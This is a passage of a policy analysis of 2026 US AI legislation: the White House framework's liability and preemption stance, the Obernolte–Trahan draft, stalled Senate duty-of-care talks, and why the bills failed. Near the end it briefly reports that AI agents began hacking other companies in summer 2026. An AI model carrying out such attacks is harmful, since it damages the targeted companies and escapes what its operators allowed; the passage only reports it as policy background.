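The framework's warning about liability appears in its section on protecting children. *Understanding America's AI Action Plan, Part II* (Tree of Woe, 2026) quotes the White House as telling Congress to avoid unclear standards for permissible content, or "open-ended liability", that could lead to excessive litigation. The framework doesn't name the AI LEAD Act, but the description fits that bill, which would allow lawsuits over emotional distress and distorted behavior, with no limit on damages and no final cutoff for suits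 over old products.

The administration also wanted to limit what states could do. It said they shouldn't regulate AI development, which it called an interstate matter that affects national security, and shouldn't "penalize AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models". Tree of Woe, a blogger who sympathizes with deregulation, compares this protection for developers to Section 230 but is unsure whether it is right.

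If "penalize" covers only fines, the families of people killed by the man who made a virus could still sue the developer for damages under state law. If it also covers damages, they could lose their best claim, and the framework proposes nothing to replace it. The states' consumer protection cases against OpenAI would be less likely to be blocked. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports that the White House did not ask Congress to override all state laws and wanted states to keep enforcing general laws that protect children.

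Morgan Lewis' *Prepping for White House's Proposed AI Framework* called Blackburn's draft the clearest example of how Congress could write the framework into law. That may be true of its child safety provisions, but its liability title seems to do what the White House warned against. The technology industry and venture capitalists praised the framework, while lawmakers in states with strong AI laws criticized it. According to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026), the framework put the administration in conflict with Republican states as well as Democratic ones.

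### The Obernolte–Trahan draft

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* reports that developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk. Federally licensed private auditors would check every six months whether developers were following the rules, and violations could bring penalties of up to $1 million a day.

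A developer would owe those penalties to the government. Roll Call's account doesn't mention any new right for victims to sue, so the families of people killed in a disaster would depend on existing law.

The draft would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, though they could still regulate how people use them. California could no longer require developers to publish summaries of their training data. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general could enforce the federal standards.

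A negligence lawsuit would probably survive preemption, because the duty of reasonable care isn't specific to AI. The Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill would be more likely to be preempted, since it applies only to frontier developers. A company would argue that the bill regulates development by making some models too risky to build. Victims would reply that it deals only with the harm those models cause. Congress could settle the dispute by stating that the preemption doesn't affect claims for damages.

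Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026) reported that state leaders were worried about losing their powers. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" and said state lawmakers had been a backstop while Congress stalled. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

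Steinhauser criticized the draft but supported its audits, which the industry group NetChoice considered too aggressive, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Wu reported that Trahan took up liability separately in October with the CLAIM Act, which would help third parties sue developers.

### The Senate talks on a duty of care

By September 2026 the most promising bill in the Senate had not been introduced. Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a "duty of care" for the most advanced AI. According to *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026), companies would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block an unsafe model, and the company could challenge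 that decision in federal court.

The commerce secretary could also demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable precautions, and could send government auditors to test its products. But it wasn't clear which precautions would count as reasonable, according to a Reuters report in Ya Libnan, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026).

Under the Senate plan, as Reuters described it, a federal official would enforce the duty before anyone was hurt, whereas a negligence suit comes after the harm. That could do more to prevent a disaster than the AI LEAD Act would, but it would not help victims unless the final bill also let them sue.

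It might even leave them worse off. The negotiators were considering a rule that would stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks, such as the use of a model to design biological weapons. If courts read "laws" to include negligence law, the families of people killed by the virus would lose their state claim without gaining a federal one. They could still sue if the rule covered only statutes such as California's, or if it included a clause like Blackburn's, which preserves the common law.

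The talks soon ran into trouble. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, reported that senators disagreed about how far the bill should go, but still considered it the most likely route to action that year. Time was also short, because the House planned to meet for only one more week before the November elections. On September 14, Trump said that existing powers were adequate, which suggested that he wouldn't sign a bill with new rules.

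By September 29 the talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether the senators could even introduce a bill before the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). That day, AI executives met Trump and signed a commitment to certain safety values. Roll Call reported that Trump called it "morally binding", which means nobody can enforce it in court. At Hawley's hearing the next day, Senator Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, said Congress needed to make sure such promises were not "empty declarations".

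### Why neither bill advanced

There is no public evidence that a particular senator or company blocked either bill. Most bills die in committee because the chair never schedules a vote, and no one is required to give a reason.

The RISE Act's lack of cosponsors is probably enough to explain why it did not advance. Lummis needed allies on the Commerce Committee, and Cruz, its chairman, was working on a different AI bill by the autumn of 2026. It is unclear whether other senators objected to the immunity or were just not interested.

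The AI LEAD Act had support from both parties but faced more visible resistance. Roll Call described Hawley's calls for regulation as putting him at odds with the White House and much of his own party. The March framework gave Republicans another reason to avoid a broad liability bill. But the framework came out almost six months after Durbin introduced the bill, so it can't explain why the Judiciary Committee took no action on the bill in 2025.

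After AI agents began hacking other companies in the summer of 2026, Congress had newer proposals to consider as alternatives to the two bills from 2025. Hawley joined Senator Murphy on a bill about those attacks, and Senator Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published her own plan for catastrophic risks on the day Trahan released the CLAIM Act (Law360). In early December, Senator Schiff proposed the MONITOR Act, which would require approval for advanced models.
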